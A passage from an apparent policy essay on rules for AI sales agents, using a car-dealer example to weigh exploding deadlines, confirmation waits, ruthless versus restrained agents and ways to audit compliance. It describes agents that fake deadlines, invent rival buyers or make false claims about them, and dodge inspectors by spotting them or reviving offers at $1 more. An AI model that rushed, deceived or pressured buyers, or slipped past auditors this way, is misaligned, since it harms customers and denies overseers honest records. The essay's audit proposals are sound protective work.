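She can read all the new messages except the loan agreement in about half a minute. The dealer hasn't lowered its price or revealed how low it would go. She may still choose the six-year loan, perhaps because she can't afford another $79 a month, but she would know what it costs.

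A rule that helps the buyer much will probably cost the dealer money sometimes. The dealer could lose the sale, since she might find the same car elsewhere for $29,000 by six o'clock the next day. It could also lose the extra profit on the six-year loan.

### What the dealer could object to

An agent's duty to get the dealer the best deal available doesn't entitle it to hurry buyers, just as a lawyer's loyalty to her client doesn't entitle her to invent a rival bidder for him. Under the rules, the dealer can still ask a high price, refuse to lower it and keep its limit secret. It would lose only the sales that depended on people not having time to look. In the example from the first section, 40 buyers in 100 accepted when hurried and 15 when not, so at a profit of $1,000 per car, giving everyone time would cost the dealer $25,000 for every hundred buyers.

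Some real deadlines leave very little time. If a manufacturer's rebate ends at midnight and the buyer opens the chat at 11:40, a compulsory hour to think would make her miss the rebate. A deadline the seller doesn't control should be exempt from the minimum, as long as the agent mentions it in its first offer.

Delay can also hurt buyers, especially someone who needs a car by Monday. Most of the rules don't slow her down, because they limit how soon the seller can withdraw an offer, not how soon she can accept it. Only the second confirmation makes her wait. The rules could let her waive it by describing her emergency in her own words, as the American rule on urgent repairs does, but they would need to ban agents from suggesting what to write.

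That wait is also the rule easiest to criticize as paternalistic. Askell and colleagues warn against an AI that is paternalistic or checks in more than necessary, and they want Claude to respect people's right to run their own lives. An agent that refused to sell a woman a car until she had called a friend would be overbearing. Asking her once more about taking on six years of debt is a smaller imposition, but she may reasonably resent it if she has already spent a month choosing the car. Firms could let a buyer skip the wait if she had received the same written terms at least a day earlier.

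### Would restrained agents lose to ruthless ones?

Experiments on AI agents trading with each other suggest that competitors who ignore the rules would gain less from ruthlessness than a careful dealer might fear. In Project Swap, a book market with 201 Anthropic employees, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing the cheapest Claude model with Opus gained six times as much. In Vaccaro's much larger set of negotiations, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

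A stronger agent may be worth more to a dealer than a pushier one. Anthropic reports that in Project Deal, agents running on Opus sold items for an average of $24.18 to agents running on the weaker Haiku, but $18.63 to other Opus agents. The comparison doesn't control for which items were sold, so differences between the items may explain part of the gap.

But being ruthless isn't the same as setting short deadlines, and none of these agents was selling to a person. When Mell and colleagues had people bargain with agents, the tough agents earned about 14% more than the fair ones. So the worry is still reasonable for a dealer whose customers negotiate for themselves.

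The order in which a buyer hears offers also matters. Suppose one dealer offers a car for $30,000 until tomorrow, and another offers the same model for $30,200 but gives her five minutes to decide. If she already has the first offer, she can turn down the second in seconds. If the five-minute offer comes first, she may sign before she hears the cheaper one.

A rule that binds everyone would solve this. Sellers might even welcome it, since in Armstrong and Zhou's two-seller market, both sellers would earn more if neither could set an exploding deadline. A large marketplace could impose the rule on its sellers' agents, and so could a developer whose model many sellers use. But sellers would still have a reason to switch to a marketplace or model without the rule, so if one developer acted alone, the main effect might be that it lost customers.

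### Checking whether agents comply

A firm can start by logging each offer's exact terms, the time it was sent, its deadline, the reason for the deadline and when the buyer replied. A program could then calculate how much reading each offer required and list the chats in which a new offer arrived before the buyer had answered the last one. This would reveal floods of offers and short deadlines with little effort, but an auditor would also need the dealer's stock and enquiry records to detect a false claim about a rival buyer.

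When outside inspectors let a deadline pass and ask again, they should do so both as the same customer and as a new one. The offer didn't really lapse if the returning customer still gets the old price, and the "special" price wasn't special if a new customer gets it the next morning. One revived offer proves little, because a manager may have changed their mind, but if 80 of 100 expired offers come back at the same price, the deadlines aren't real.

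An occasional lapse is harder to find. If one in ten expired offers is still available, an inspector has to test 29 expired offers to have a 95% chance of finding one that is. The firm might also learn to recognise inspectors, so they would need ordinary-looking accounts and varied questions. A dealer could avoid matching the original price exactly by reviving every offer at $1 more, so inspectors should record how much the price changed.

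To test whether honest, fairly long deadlines still rush people, which neither check shows, a firm could pause a random tenth of its sales just before they become final. It would hold the car and the price for a day, send those buyers a neutral statement of the total cost, and ask whether they still want the deal. If 80 out of 400 say no, about 20% of buyers change their minds when given a day, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. At that rate, the test would cost the firm about 2% of its sales, or a fifth of the tenth it paused.

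Not all of those 80 buyers were rushed. Some may have found out overnight that they needed the money for something else. The firm could randomly give some customers an hour to decide and others a week, then pause a tenth of the sales in each group. If 22% withdraw after the short deadline and 6% after the long one, hurry probably explains most of the difference. The firm should count buyers who don't answer separately, because they may have forgotten to reply rather than changed their minds.

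Asking customers what the loan costs in total is harder than asking whether they feel satisfied, but much more useful. Their answer about the cost is either right or wrong, whereas people in Project Deal rated their deals as equally fair whether they had a strong agent or a weak one.

An independent body could run these tests before a firm deploys an agent. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients and pass a licensing exam, and they suggest that AI agents may need something similar. They would also test whether the agent has understood its client. A sales agent's exam could also include a simulated buyer who is tired, in a hurry and about to choose the wrong loan.
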